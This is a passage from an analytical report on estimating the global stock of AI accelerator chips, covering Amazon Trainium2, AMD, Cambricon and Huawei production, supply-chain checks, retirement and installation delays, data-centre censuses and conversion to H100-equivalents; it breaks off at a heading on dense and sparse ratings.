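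Google also no longer owns every TPU. SemiAnalysis reported that Google would sell TPU systems to outside customers, including Anthropic, which wanted at least 1 million TPUs. Epoch AI assumes that Google owned all the TPUs made through 2025 and that direct sales began in 2026. Tom's Hardware names MediaTek as a co-developer of the v7 alongside Broadcom, and a count based on Broadcom's revenue would miss any TPUs that Google buys through MediaTek.

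### Amazon: 2.5 million chips or 1.4 million

Amazon rents out its Trainium chips through its cloud service instead of selling them, and its published revenue figure for Trainium also includes Graviton, its general-purpose processor. In early January 2026, Epoch AI therefore estimated the number of Trainium2s from the data centres that house them.

Epoch AI started with two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. It used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that New Carlisle had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips online at the end of 2025 and Madison had about 320,000. Amazon has confirmed that New Carlisle uses Trainium2, but not that Madison does.

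Two campuses do not make up Amazon's whole fleet, so Epoch AI had to estimate what fraction of it they held:

**all Trainium2s = chips at the two campuses ÷ (campuses' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)**

SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, most of which predated the two campuses, was about 15% of its capacity by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimated that the campuses held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s. It roughly guessed that Anthropic accounted for 60% to 90% of all Trainium2s.

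Using the middle of each range gives a total of about 1.8 million chips. Epoch AI's simulation gives 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Its first published estimate was 2.5 million. Reaching 2.5 million from the 1.03 million chips at the campuses requires both shares to be at the bottom of their ranges.

On February 5, 2026, Amazon announced in its quarterly results that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%* reports that chief executive Andy Jassy told investors the number was "over 1.4 million". The total was probably below 1.5 million, since he would otherwise have used a higher figure.

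"Landed" could mean that the chips had arrived at Amazon's data centres or were already running. Amazon said in the same sentence that customers had reserved all the capacity, which suggests the chips were running. If so, Amazon had received more than 1.4 million, since some chips would still have been waiting for installation. However, the figure appears to describe early February, and Epoch AI wanted a total for the end of December, about five weeks earlier. Epoch AI projected that Amazon was adding about 390,000 chips a quarter by then, or about 150,000 in five weeks.

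These two corrections work in opposite directions. If chips take about five weeks to start running after delivery, the chips running on February 5 are those Amazon had received by the end of December, and 1.4 million is the right figure for both the chips running and the chips delivered. Epoch AI uses it as the central estimate and suggests a margin of about 10% either way.

The disclosure implies that the two campuses held about 74% of all Trainium2s, close to the most that Epoch AI's ranges allow. Some of the earlier evidence had also suggested a high share. Amazon said that Trainium2 revenue grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, just as New Carlisle was starting up, and SemiAnalysis described Anthropic as the only large outside user. Morgan Stanley had also forecast in February 2025 that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Adding roughly 300,000 for 2024 gives 1.4 million.

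On March 23, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million. The table on its chip-production page dates from January and still has the old figures. It lists 125,000 Trainium2s for each of the first three quarters of 2024, a total of 375,000, which is more than the 300,000 that Epoch AI now estimates for the whole year. In a note beside the figures, Epoch AI says it is relatively confident that shipments exceeded 2 million in 2024 and 2025. Anyone who uses the table without checking the changelog will overstate Amazon's fleet.

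The correction removed about 740,000 H100e. That is less than 4% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but it reduced the estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity by 44%.

The revised figures are still not fully consistent. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had received about 750,000 Trainium2s by the middle of 2025 and that the two campuses had about the same number online by then. That would leave none for other customers or for Anthropic's earlier capacity, and none waiting to be installed. Either Amazon received more of its chips in early 2025 than Epoch AI assumes, or the data-centre estimate is too high.

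Amazon's other AI chips add a smaller uncertainty. Estimates for the older Trainium1 and Inferentia range from 200,000 to 1 million units in 2024. Each has about 30% of a Trainium2's rated speed, so even 1 million would make up only about a fifth of the capacity of Amazon's own chips. The newer Trainium3 could soon matter more. Jassy said in February 2026 that Amazon had "just started shipping" it and that he expected customers to commit to nearly all the supply by mid-year, according to CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS' $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy*. Epoch AI's methodology leaves Trainium3 out for lack of evidence.

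### AMD: one revenue figure for two products

AMD sells its Instinct AI chips on the open market, as Nvidia does, but it usually combines their revenue with that of its EPYC server processors. However, it said Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, mostly from the MI300X, which cost $10,000 to $15,000. At $12,500 each, $5 billion would buy 400,000 chips. If most buyers paid about $10,000, as Microsoft reportedly did, the figure would be 500,000.

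For 2025, Epoch AI also has to estimate Instinct revenue. For the second quarter, it puts Instinct at 25% to 40% of AMD's $3.24 billion in data-centre revenue, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The number of chips is therefore uncertain by a factor of 1.6, even if prices are known exactly. The estimate also depends on the mix of models sold, because the MI350X, which AMD launched that June, costs $22,000 to $25,000, about twice as much as the MI300X.

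### Cambricon: a count from the annual report

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is much smaller than Huawei but discloses far more. According to its annual report for 2025, it made 127,673 chips and sold 117,436. These totals cover all its products, including small chips for devices outside data centres, so Epoch AI has to work out how many were Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip.

The growth rates in the report imply that Cambricon made about 25,000 chips in 2024 and sold about 39,000. Epoch AI treats the 25,000 as Siyuan 590s and the other 14,000 as small chips, with revenue of about 470 yuan per small chip. At the same price, small-chip revenue for 2025 represents about 7,200 chips, leaving about 110,000 Siyuan 590s.

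The calculation for 2024 is uncertain because it compares chips made with chips sold, and a company can sell chips it made the year before. But outside analysts also estimated 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s for that year. For 2025, the total sold sets a firm upper limit. Even if Cambricon sold twice as many small chips as Epoch AI thinks, it would still have sold about 103,000 Siyuan 590s.

Converting Cambricon's chip counts into capacity adds more uncertainty because public specifications are scarce and inconsistent. Epoch AI uses 0.26 H100e per chip, which gives about 29,000 H100e for 2025. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed to produce 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of the advanced Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. Treating all 500,000 as advanced chips would overstate the added capacity even if Cambricon met its target.

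### Huawei: conflicting estimates

For Huawei's Ascend chips, Epoch AI relies on outside estimates from SemiAnalysis, the investment research firm Bernstein, the Chinese news site 36Kr, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department. The two main Ascend models in 2024 and 2025 were the 910B and the newer 910C.

| Source | 910B, 2024 | 910C, 2024 | 910B, 2025 | 910C, 2025 | Total, 2025 |
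|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 | 50,000 | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 450,000 | | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| 36Kr | 400,000 | | | | |
| Financial Times | 200,000 | | | | |
| Bloomberg | | | | 300,000 | |
| US Commerce Department | | | | | 200,000 |

Epoch AI settled on estimates of 450,000 chips for 2024 and 800,000 for 2025, including 600,000 910Cs. For 2025, it gave the most weight to SemiAnalysis's estimate because that analysis was much more detailed than the others, which were known mainly from press reports.

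The SemiAnalysis and Bernstein chip totals for 2025 differ by only 15%, but the two sources assume different mixes of the 910B and the 910C, which has more than twice the 910B's rated speed. With Epoch AI's weights, the SemiAnalysis figures amount to about 560,000 H100e and Bernstein's to about 390,000, a difference of more than 40%.

The estimates may differ partly because the sources counted different things. Bloomberg's figure covers only the 910C, so it is not comparable with the totals. The Commerce Department's 200,000 may include only chips made entirely within China, which would exclude much of Huawei's output. Before the United States tightened its export controls, Huawei obtained many of its logic dies from TSMC through an intermediary and much of its memory from South Korea. The Financial Times figure for 2024 is half of 36Kr's estimate for the same chip and less than half of the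 SemiAnalysis and Bernstein estimates, and differences in scope do not obviously explain the gap.

Even 800,000 is disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations used that number as a "very aggressive" assumption for 2025 and called it double the highest public estimates, although SemiAnalysis's figure is almost the same.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. This time it based the estimate on memory supply, because Huawei appears to have access to more logic dies than it can use. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, while its baseline for Ascend needed at most 20,000.

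| Ascend model | Source of memory | Estimated chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly from China's CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei's output for the year could be 240,000 chips counting only those with Chinese HBM, 990,000 counting those with Chinese memory of any kind, or 1.5 million counting all of them. Sources that agree on production could therefore report figures that differ sixfold.

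The HBM stockpile is the least certain large item. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte HBM stacks before US controls took effect, and that 80% of them went to Huawei. That gives Huawei 166 million gigabytes. Ascends made in late 2024 and in 2025 used about 122 million, including the memory in chips lost in packaging. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and memory smuggled in 2025 adds another 150,000.

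The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so small changes in the assumptions can change it a lot. If Huawei received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, the memory left over would be enough for only 150,000 chips. The smuggling figures are even less reliable. Epoch AI bases them on unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls them highly speculative.

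The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. But Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware, which would be only $8,000 per chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. The 950PR may sell for much less because its memory is cheaper, and Huawei may keep some chips for its own use, but the 1.5 million figure could also be too high.

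Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips total 880,000 H100e in capacity, less than half of what Broadcom's TPU shipments added in the third quarter of 2026.

### Counting from the supply side

Component supply can also limit how many chips other companies make. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks three inputs that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all need: advanced logic wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into logic dies), advanced packaging (mainly TSMC's CoWoS process) and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

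The method starts with an estimate of chips sold and works backwards. For packaging, the calculation is:

**packaging wafers needed = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share that survive packaging)**

Epoch AI assumes that chips are packaged about eight weeks before they are sold, so it assigns two thirds of the packaging for each quarter's sales to the quarter before. It then compares the total with TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC does not publish that figure, but industry reports put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Epoch AI estimates the size of the memory market from manufacturers' revenue and market shares.

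The resulting limit on the number of chips depends on which chips the companies build, so an analyst cannot work it out from the supply of memory alone. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers sold $11.2 billion of HBM in the last quarter of 2025. At $15 per gigabyte, that is enough for 2.6 million of Nvidia's B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each, or 9.3 million H100s, which have 80.

A supply limit is also useful for estimating chip production only when companies are close to it. The four designers used 98% of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2024 and 99% in early 2025. After TSMC expanded, their share fell to between 83% and 86%. Memory then became scarce, and their share of HBM reached 97% in the last quarter of 2025. They used only about 10% of advanced logic wafers that year, so wafer supply is almost no help in estimating how many AI chips they made.

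A check against packaging supply can miss an error as large as the one in the Trainium2 estimate. Packaging was in short supply for part of the period, and Amazon used roughly 7% of the capacity in 2025. At the production rate implied by the old estimate of 2.5 million chips, Amazon would have used about 12%, and the four companies' total would have risen from 87% to about 92%, which would still have been possible. In early 2025 the extra chips would have pushed the total above 100%, but the uncertainty in TSMC's capacity is large enough to explain that excess.

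Epoch AI's component model is also not fully independent of its chip counts, since it uses those counts to calculate how many components each company needed. Comparisons with other analysts' estimates provide a better test. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 187,000. For AMD in 2025, JP Morgan estimated 52,000 and Epoch AI 55,000. The largest gap is for TPUs in 2024, where JP Morgan estimated 70,000 wafers for Broadcom, 37% more than Epoch AI's 51,000 for Google. JP Morgan may have included chips that Broadcom made for other customers, such as Meta, but it has not published its method, so the gap could also mean that Epoch AI's TPU count is too low.

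Assumptions about timing also affect the result. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI assumed that manufacturers finished logic dies 16 weeks before a chip shipped, compared with 10 weeks in the later model, and treated inventories differently. With these earlier assumptions, it found that the four companies used more than 90% of both packaging and memory in 2025, and about 12% of logic wafers.

Supply data can be used to find buyers that a sales count leaves out. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not assign 36% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), worth about $2.65 billion, to the four US companies. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China that December, just before US export controls took effect. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte, those stacks would have been worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, more than half of the unassigned amount. Much of the memory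 in Huawei's stockpile probably came from these shipments.

Component use measures the number of chips built, which can be well above the number sold. When the United States restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off inventory equivalent to 600,000 to 700,000 of the chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia also held about 700,000 H200s at the end of the year. These chips had used wafers, packaging and memory but had not reached a customer's data centre.

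## From chips sold to chips running

Analysts estimate the installed fleet by subtracting retired chips and chips not yet running from total sales. Companies rarely publish either number, so analysts assume a service life and a delay between sale and first use. How much each assumption matters depends mostly on how fast sales are growing.

### Retirement and delay in a growing fleet

If sales have long been growing by a factor of g each year, the total of all chips ever sold grows by the same factor. The total x years ago was therefore g^(−x) times today's total, and both corrections follow from this.

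If every chip lasts exactly L years, the retired chips are the ones sold more than L years ago:

**retired share of all chips sold = g^(−L)**

If every chip takes d years to start running, the installed chips are the ones sold at least d years ago:

**installed share of all chips sold = g^(−d)**

When sales grow fast, few chips are old enough to retire, but a large share were sold in the past few months. If sales triple every year and chips last five years, the retired share of all chips sold is 3^(−5), or 0.4%. With 2.5-fold growth and a three-year life, it is 6.4%. A six-month delay between sale and operation has a much larger effect. With sales tripling every year, 3^(−0.5), or 58%, of all chips sold have started running, and the other 42% have not.

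| Growth in sales per year | Retired, five-year life | Waiting, three-month delay | Waiting, six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.4% | 24% | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.0% | 20% | 37% |
| 2-fold | 3.1% | 16% | 29% |
| 1.5-fold | 13% | 10% | 18% |
| 1.2-fold | 40% | 4% | 9% |

If a chip's service life starts when it is installed, the two corrections combine into one formula:

**share running = g^(−d) × (1 − g^(−L))**

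Assuming threefold annual growth, the delay formula estimates that 15.2 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then if the delay is three months, and 11.5 million if it is six. These estimates are close to Epoch AI's 16 million and 12 million.

When growth slows enough, the correction for retired chips becomes larger than the correction for the delay between sale and use. The two are equal when g^(−L) = 1 − g^(−d), where g is the annual growth factor, L is the chips' life in years, and d is the delay in years. With a three-month delay, this happens at annual growth of about 57% if chips last five years and 89% if they last three.

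These thresholds apply only after growth has been steady for years. If sales tripled every year and then suddenly levelled off, the share of waiting chips would start falling immediately, but the chips from the boom would still have years of service left. With a five-year life and a three-month delay, retired chips would not outnumber waiting ones until almost four years after the slowdown.

The growth factor must also use the same unit as the fleet. In the AI 2027 forecast, for example, the number of chips grows 1.65-fold a year but capacity grows about 2.2-fold. With those rates and a five-year life, 8% of all chips sold would be retired, but only 2% of the capacity sold. Retirement therefore affects a count of chips more than a count of H100e.

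### How long chips last

Evidence on the lifespan of AI chips is thin, and the available failure data predate Blackwell. In estimating Nvidia's total computing power through 2024, Epoch AI assumed an average chip life of five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. It chose five years as a midpoint between the failure rates of two clusters. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer over six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each GPU. Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, a rate of one failure per GPU every nine years.

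Many of these failures did not destroy the chip, so its life should be longer than the average time between failures. But failures can also strike new chips, which the fixed-life formula ignores. If a constant fraction h of the working chips dies each year, the lost share of all chips sold is:

**lost share = h ÷ (h + ln g)**

Here ln g is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, about 1.1 when sales triple every year. If every failure were permanent, 9% of all chips sold would be dead at the Llama rate and 24% at the Titan rate. If only one failure in ten were permanent, the losses would be 1% and 3%. Without data on how many failures are permanent, the 0.4% from the fixed-life formula is best read as a low estimate. Even a modest spread in lifespans raises it. With Epoch AI's average lifespan of five years and its standard deviation, the retired share is about 1.6%.

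Still, retirement has to be fast to change the total much. Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's cumulative capacity at the start of 2025 at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic if chips last three years on average, and about 4 × 10^21 if they last nine. Both assumptions gave growth of 2.3-fold a year. Scrapping all of Nvidia's Volta chips, its main AI generation before the A100, would have removed only about 2% of capacity at the end of 2024.

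Owners can also retire chips that still work. An A100 needs about 2,900 watts of data-centre power per H100e, compared with about 830 for a Blackwell chip in a GB200 system. An owner who cannot get more electricity could therefore replace A100s with Blackwells and have about 3.5 times the computing capacity for the same power.

There is little sign that this has happened on a large scale. Epoch AI assumes that in 2023 CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 GPUs from 2022, but it expects no retirements in 2026 because demand for older chips remains strong. A chip that leaves one data centre can reappear in another. Epoch AI estimates that if owners sell their GPUs after three years, second-hand chips could account for up to a twelfth of Nvidia's total capacity. An analyst who missed the transfers could count these chips twice.

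Accounting depreciation is a poor substitute for service life. Epoch AI assumes a six-year schedule in estimating costs at Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis. On that schedule, the company records $6 billion of equipment as an expense of $1 billion a year. The schedule spreads out the purchase cost, but the owner can scrap the chips earlier or keep them running longer. Market prices appear to fall faster than the schedule implies. A100s and H100s appear to have sold for about half their original price two years after release, although their rated speed had not changed.

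### Chips waiting for power and buildings

The more important number, the delay, is also poorly documented. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts running between 1.5 and 6 months after it is sold, with a middle value of 3 months. On that assumption, about 69% of the capacity Google owned at the end of 2025 was running, and about 74% of Meta's. Google's share is lower because its fleet had grown faster, 3.7-fold in a year compared with 2.8-fold at Meta. These percentages are calculated from the assumed delay, so they are not evidence for it.

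In early 2025, many buyers of GB200 systems had to wait months after delivery to run them because the racks overheated. Applying a single average delay to the whole year would overstate the number of chips running during those months.

CoreWeave has disclosed more than most companies. Epoch AI puts CoreWeave's delay at about five weeks by the end of 2025, partly because storing a full quarter's chips would have tied up billions of dollars. The faster installation CoreWeave reported late that year covered more than 50,000 Blackwell chips. But the company counted from when it got access to the data-centre space, so its figure may leave out time the chips spent waiting for a building.

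Epoch AI's figures for CoreWeave's waiting chips conflict. It says the company had 79,000 GPUs in storage at the end of 2025 and about 497,000 in operation, but puts the total at only 520,000. The 79,000 is about the number CoreWeave would have needed for all the capacity it planned to add in the next quarter. With a five-week delay, it would have bought only about 40% of them, or some 32,000, by the end of December. That would be 6% of its GPUs, far below the shares waiting at Google and Meta in Epoch AI's model.

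Shortages of power and space continued in 2026. Cawley (2026), in *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*, reported in November that AI companies were filling new data centres as soon as they were finished. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, reported that New Mexico had blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45-gigawatt power plant at one of OpenAI's Stargate sites. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius was struggling to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant. Nebius had agreed to supply Microsoft with computing capacity in nine stages, and seven depended on that plant starting up in 2026.

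Such delays are hard to convert into a number of idle chips. The New Mexico site was due to open in 2027, so its operators may not have bought most of its chips yet. Epoch AI argues that a lasting shortage of places to install chips would eventually reduce sales, because customers would stop buying hardware they could not use. Strong sales are therefore some evidence that earlier chips were installed, but sales can stay strong for a while after a shortage begins. If sales were growing 2.5-fold a year and the typical delay rose from three months to six, the installed share would fall from 80% to 63%, possibly before any customer reduced its orders.

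Applying an average delay to every chip can also give the wrong installed share. Epoch AI gives the example of an industry that installs a third of its chips almost immediately and stores the rest for a year. If sales tripled every year, 56% of all chips sold would be installed. Applying the average delay of eight months to every chip would give 48%, and applying the one-year delay would give only 33%.

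A count that starts from revenue already excludes Nvidia's unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, so it needs no correction for that stock at this stage.

### Counting data centres

Analysts can check these corrections by looking for the data centres. Epoch AI maintains a public census of large sites, which its researchers find through news reports, permits and satellite images. They then look for the large cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Repeated images also show when land clearing starts and when the buildings get their roofs.

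Cooling equipment gives an estimate of power because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

IT power is the maximum electricity drawn by servers and networking equipment. The overhead covers heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit document corresponds to almost exactly the same amount. Elsewhere, power estimates from Epoch AI's model have ranged from 77% to 118% of reference values, though the model was tuned partly on those values. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

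Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and first estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's fleet is especially hard to count from above because its standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside. The estimated Trainium2 total needed a large correction after Amazon published its own figure.

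If the type of chip is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of what the owner had bought a quarter earlier. The census's chip counts therefore depend partly on the sales data, so the census is strongest as a check on power and construction dates. When inferring chip types, Epoch AI tries to use only ownership data that does not come from the census.

| Date | Sites in census | Reported size | Reported share of world capacity |
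|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 2.5 million H100e | about 15% of chips delivered |
| July 2026 | more than 60 | 12 million H100e | 27% of chips deployed |
| September 2026 | 86 | | 44% |
| Late November and early December 2026 | 99 | 15.7 gigawatts of IT power | 46% of chips deployed |

The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and the September figures come from its *AI data centers*. Epoch AI is also the source for the 99 sites and their power. The latest coverage estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from 30% to 79%.

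### Does the July census include unfinished sites?

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported the July figures, which include sites under construction as well as operating ones. Epoch AI adds a planned data centre once construction has started and completion looks likely. By mid-November, 76 sites were operating and 20 were under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which republishes the data.

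It is less clear whether the 12 million H100e includes chips not yet installed. Epoch AI normally keeps current and future capacity apart. For example, its *AI data centers updates* lists a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100e now and a projected 141,000. Including full projections would greatly inflate a total, since the unfinished site in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* alone has a projected 5.1 million H100e for late 2028.

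The July figures are inconsistent if they count only running chips. If 12 million H100e was 27% of deployed capacity, the world had about 44 million H100e in operation. But even if total sales, which were 20 million by the end of 2025, kept tripling each year, they would have reached only about 38 million by the end of July. If chips started running three months after they were sold, about 29 million would have been in operation by then.

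The 12 million may have been right and the 27% out of date or calculated on a different base. The census would then have covered about 41% of the running fleet, close to the 44% Epoch AI reported in September. Or the 27% may have been right and the 12 million may have included some unfinished capacity, in which case only about 8 million H100e was running at those sites. It is safest to treat 12 million as an upper limit on what was running there.

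The distinction between current and planned capacity matters even more for individual projects. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* put Stargate's operating capacity at 0.3 gigawatts, all of it in Abilene, Texas, compared with more than 9 gigawatts projected by 2029. Estimates of current capacity also differ, and Epoch AI's March figure for the Abilene site was 590 megawatts of IT power, about twice the April figure.

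The census is more useful as a minimum for the world's fleet than as a way to estimate its total. Epoch AI calculates the census's coverage from its chip sales data, so dividing the census total by that coverage returns the sales-based figure, not an independent estimate. The five largest sites in the census average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt, and Amazon's Trainium2 site in Indiana, the least efficient of the five, has about 790. At those rates, the census's 15.7 gigawatts in late November would hold between 12 million and 17 million H100e, and any estimate of the world's fleet should be higher than that.

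### Turning gigawatts into chips

Companies often disclose their electrical capacity but not their number of chips. Converting one into the other requires the power of the whole server, plus an allowance for networking and other equipment:

**number of chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × IT overhead)**

Epoch AI multiplies server power by an overhead factor of 1.14. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its share of the server's total power is 1,275 watts, which the overhead raises to 1,454 watts.

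| Chip | Server power per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 813 W | 926 W | 0.32 | 2,900 W |
| H100 or H200 | 1,275 W | 1,454 W | 1 | 1,454 W |
| GB200 | 1,833 W | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 826 W |

CoreWeave's accounts support the H100 figure. In 2024, the company added 197,000 GPUs, nearly all of them H100s or H200s, and 290 megawatts of capacity. That is 1,472 watts per GPU, about 1% more than the figure calculated from server specifications.

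OpenAI disclosed capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It mainly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so it is reasonable to keep the old chips in the count and convert each year's added power to chips separately. The calculation below assumes that all the disclosed power is IT power. It also assumes that A100s and H100s each used half the power in 2023, that all the power added in 2024 went to H100s and H200s, and that 70% of the power added in 2025 went to Blackwells.

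| End of year | Total power | Power added | H100e added | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | | | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 0.4 GW | 275,000 | 378,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.3 GW | 1,370,000 | 1,750,000 |

Epoch AI's fuller model gives 384,000 H100e for 2024 and 1.74 million for 2025. The close match is partly by design, since the 70% is roughly the share implied by Epoch AI's mix of chips. The 2025 total would be about 1.27 million if all the power added that year had gone to Hoppers, and 1.95 million if it had all gone to Blackwells. The mix also depends on the installation delay, because a longer delay means more of the chips switched on in 2025 were Hoppers.

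The 2023 figure is the least certain. An all-A100 fleet would have totaled 69,000 H100e, and an all-H100 fleet 138,000. OpenAI also appears to have rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 gigawatt. An error of 0.05 gigawatts would change the 2023 estimate by 25% but the 2025 power figure by less than 3%.

The other big question is whether the gigawatts include cooling and other building loads. If they do, less power is available for chips, and OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 could be as low as about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance. OpenAI's spending on cloud computing supports the higher figure, since its reported $16.3 billion in 2025 implies about 1.64 million H100e at typical rental prices. For 2024, the same method gives 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the estimate based on power.

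Converting electrical capacity to computing capacity at a single rate would miss much of this growth. OpenAI's electrical capacity grew 3.2-fold in 2025, while its computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold because the new chips did more work per watt. Dividing the entire 1.9 gigawatts by the H100's 1,454 watts would give only 1.3 million H100e.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the chips sold by early 2026 needed more than 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts per H100e. Even a GB200 needs more than that per H100e once its server and networking are included, so the 10 gigawatts may cover little more than the chips themselves. Using it as the power of whole data centres would make the fleet look more efficient than it is.

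An analyst who starts from electricity bills instead of capacity must also correct for idle time and maintenance, which keep large AI data centres at 60% to 80% of their maximum power on average, according to Epoch AI. A site that averages 70 megawatts could have enough chips to draw 100.

### What public records miss

Before satellite censuses, researchers tried to measure the fleet using company announcements and lists of supercomputers. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Their dataset contained about 1.2 million chips, or 9% to 13% of the estimated 9.6 million to 13.1 million produced. They estimated that it covered 10% to 20% of existing capacity, measured by computing performance.

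The low coverage does not mean the other chips were idle. Pilz and colleagues included only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the largest one at the time, which by March 2025 meant roughly 2,000 H100s, and they had to rely on what owners chose to publish. Their dataset included about half the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, so it covered the most prominent machines much better than the fleet as a whole.

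Researchers can scale up such a sample only if the missing systems resemble the known ones. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's fleet through 2024, known clusters accounted for only about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and it assumed that the rest came from the same mix of chips. Removing the largest known cluster in each quarter left the estimated total almost unchanged, so the result did not depend on any single giant site. That test cannot detect a type of chip that owners rarely disclose. Pilz and colleagues had this problem with Google's TPUs, because Google publishes little about where it installs them.

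## Weighting chips by arithmetic speed and number format

To combine counts of different chips into one total, an analyst has to weight each type, usually by the maker's rated arithmetic speed. But a chip has at least one rated speed for every number format it supports, and the choice of speed can change an estimate of the world's fleet by half.

### From rated speed to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's definition of the H100-equivalent is:

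**H100e per chip = the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's**

The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which can be floating-point (FP8), a format that covers a wide range of sizes, or integers (INT8), which are evenly spaced. By industry convention, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations.

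A chip's weight in Epoch AI's database is its H100e for a quarter divided by the number of units. For the first quarter of 2022, Epoch AI lists 147,645 A100s and 46,554 H100e, or 0.315 H100e per chip. Multiplying this weight by 1,979 gives the A100's rating, 624 trillion operations per second. The same steps give the other ratings below.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | H100e |
|---|---|---|
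| TPU v4 | 275 trillion | 0.14 |
| H20 | 296 trillion | 0.15 |
| A100 | 624 trillion | 0.32 |
| Trainium2 | 1,334 trillion | 0.67 |
| TPU v6e | 1,836 trillion | 0.93 |
| H100 and H200 | 1,979 trillion | 1 |
| TPU v7 | 4,614 trillion | 2.33 |
| GB200 and GB300, per GPU | 5,000 trillion | 2.53 |

Some of these weights are approximate. Epoch AI labels its Blackwell entries B200 and B300 but assigns them the ratings of the chips in GB200 and GB300 systems, which You and colleagues put 10% above those of the standalone versions. If a fifth of all Blackwells were standalone, the estimate of Blackwell capacity would be about 2% too high.

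Huawei's chips are a bigger problem. Published 16-bit ratings for the Ascend 910B range from 280 trillion to 400 trillion operations per second, and Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for the 910C. You and colleagues assume that the 910C runs about twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16. If it were no faster in 8 bits, the 600,000 910Cs they estimate for 2025 would add about 230,000 H100e instead of 460,000.

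The A100's 8-bit rating is for integers, and the chip has no 8-bit floating-point format. A developer who trains in FP8 on H100s would have to use 16-bit numbers on A100s, which each perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. For that job, an A100 counts as 0.16 of an H100, half its usual weight.

### Dense and sparse ratings

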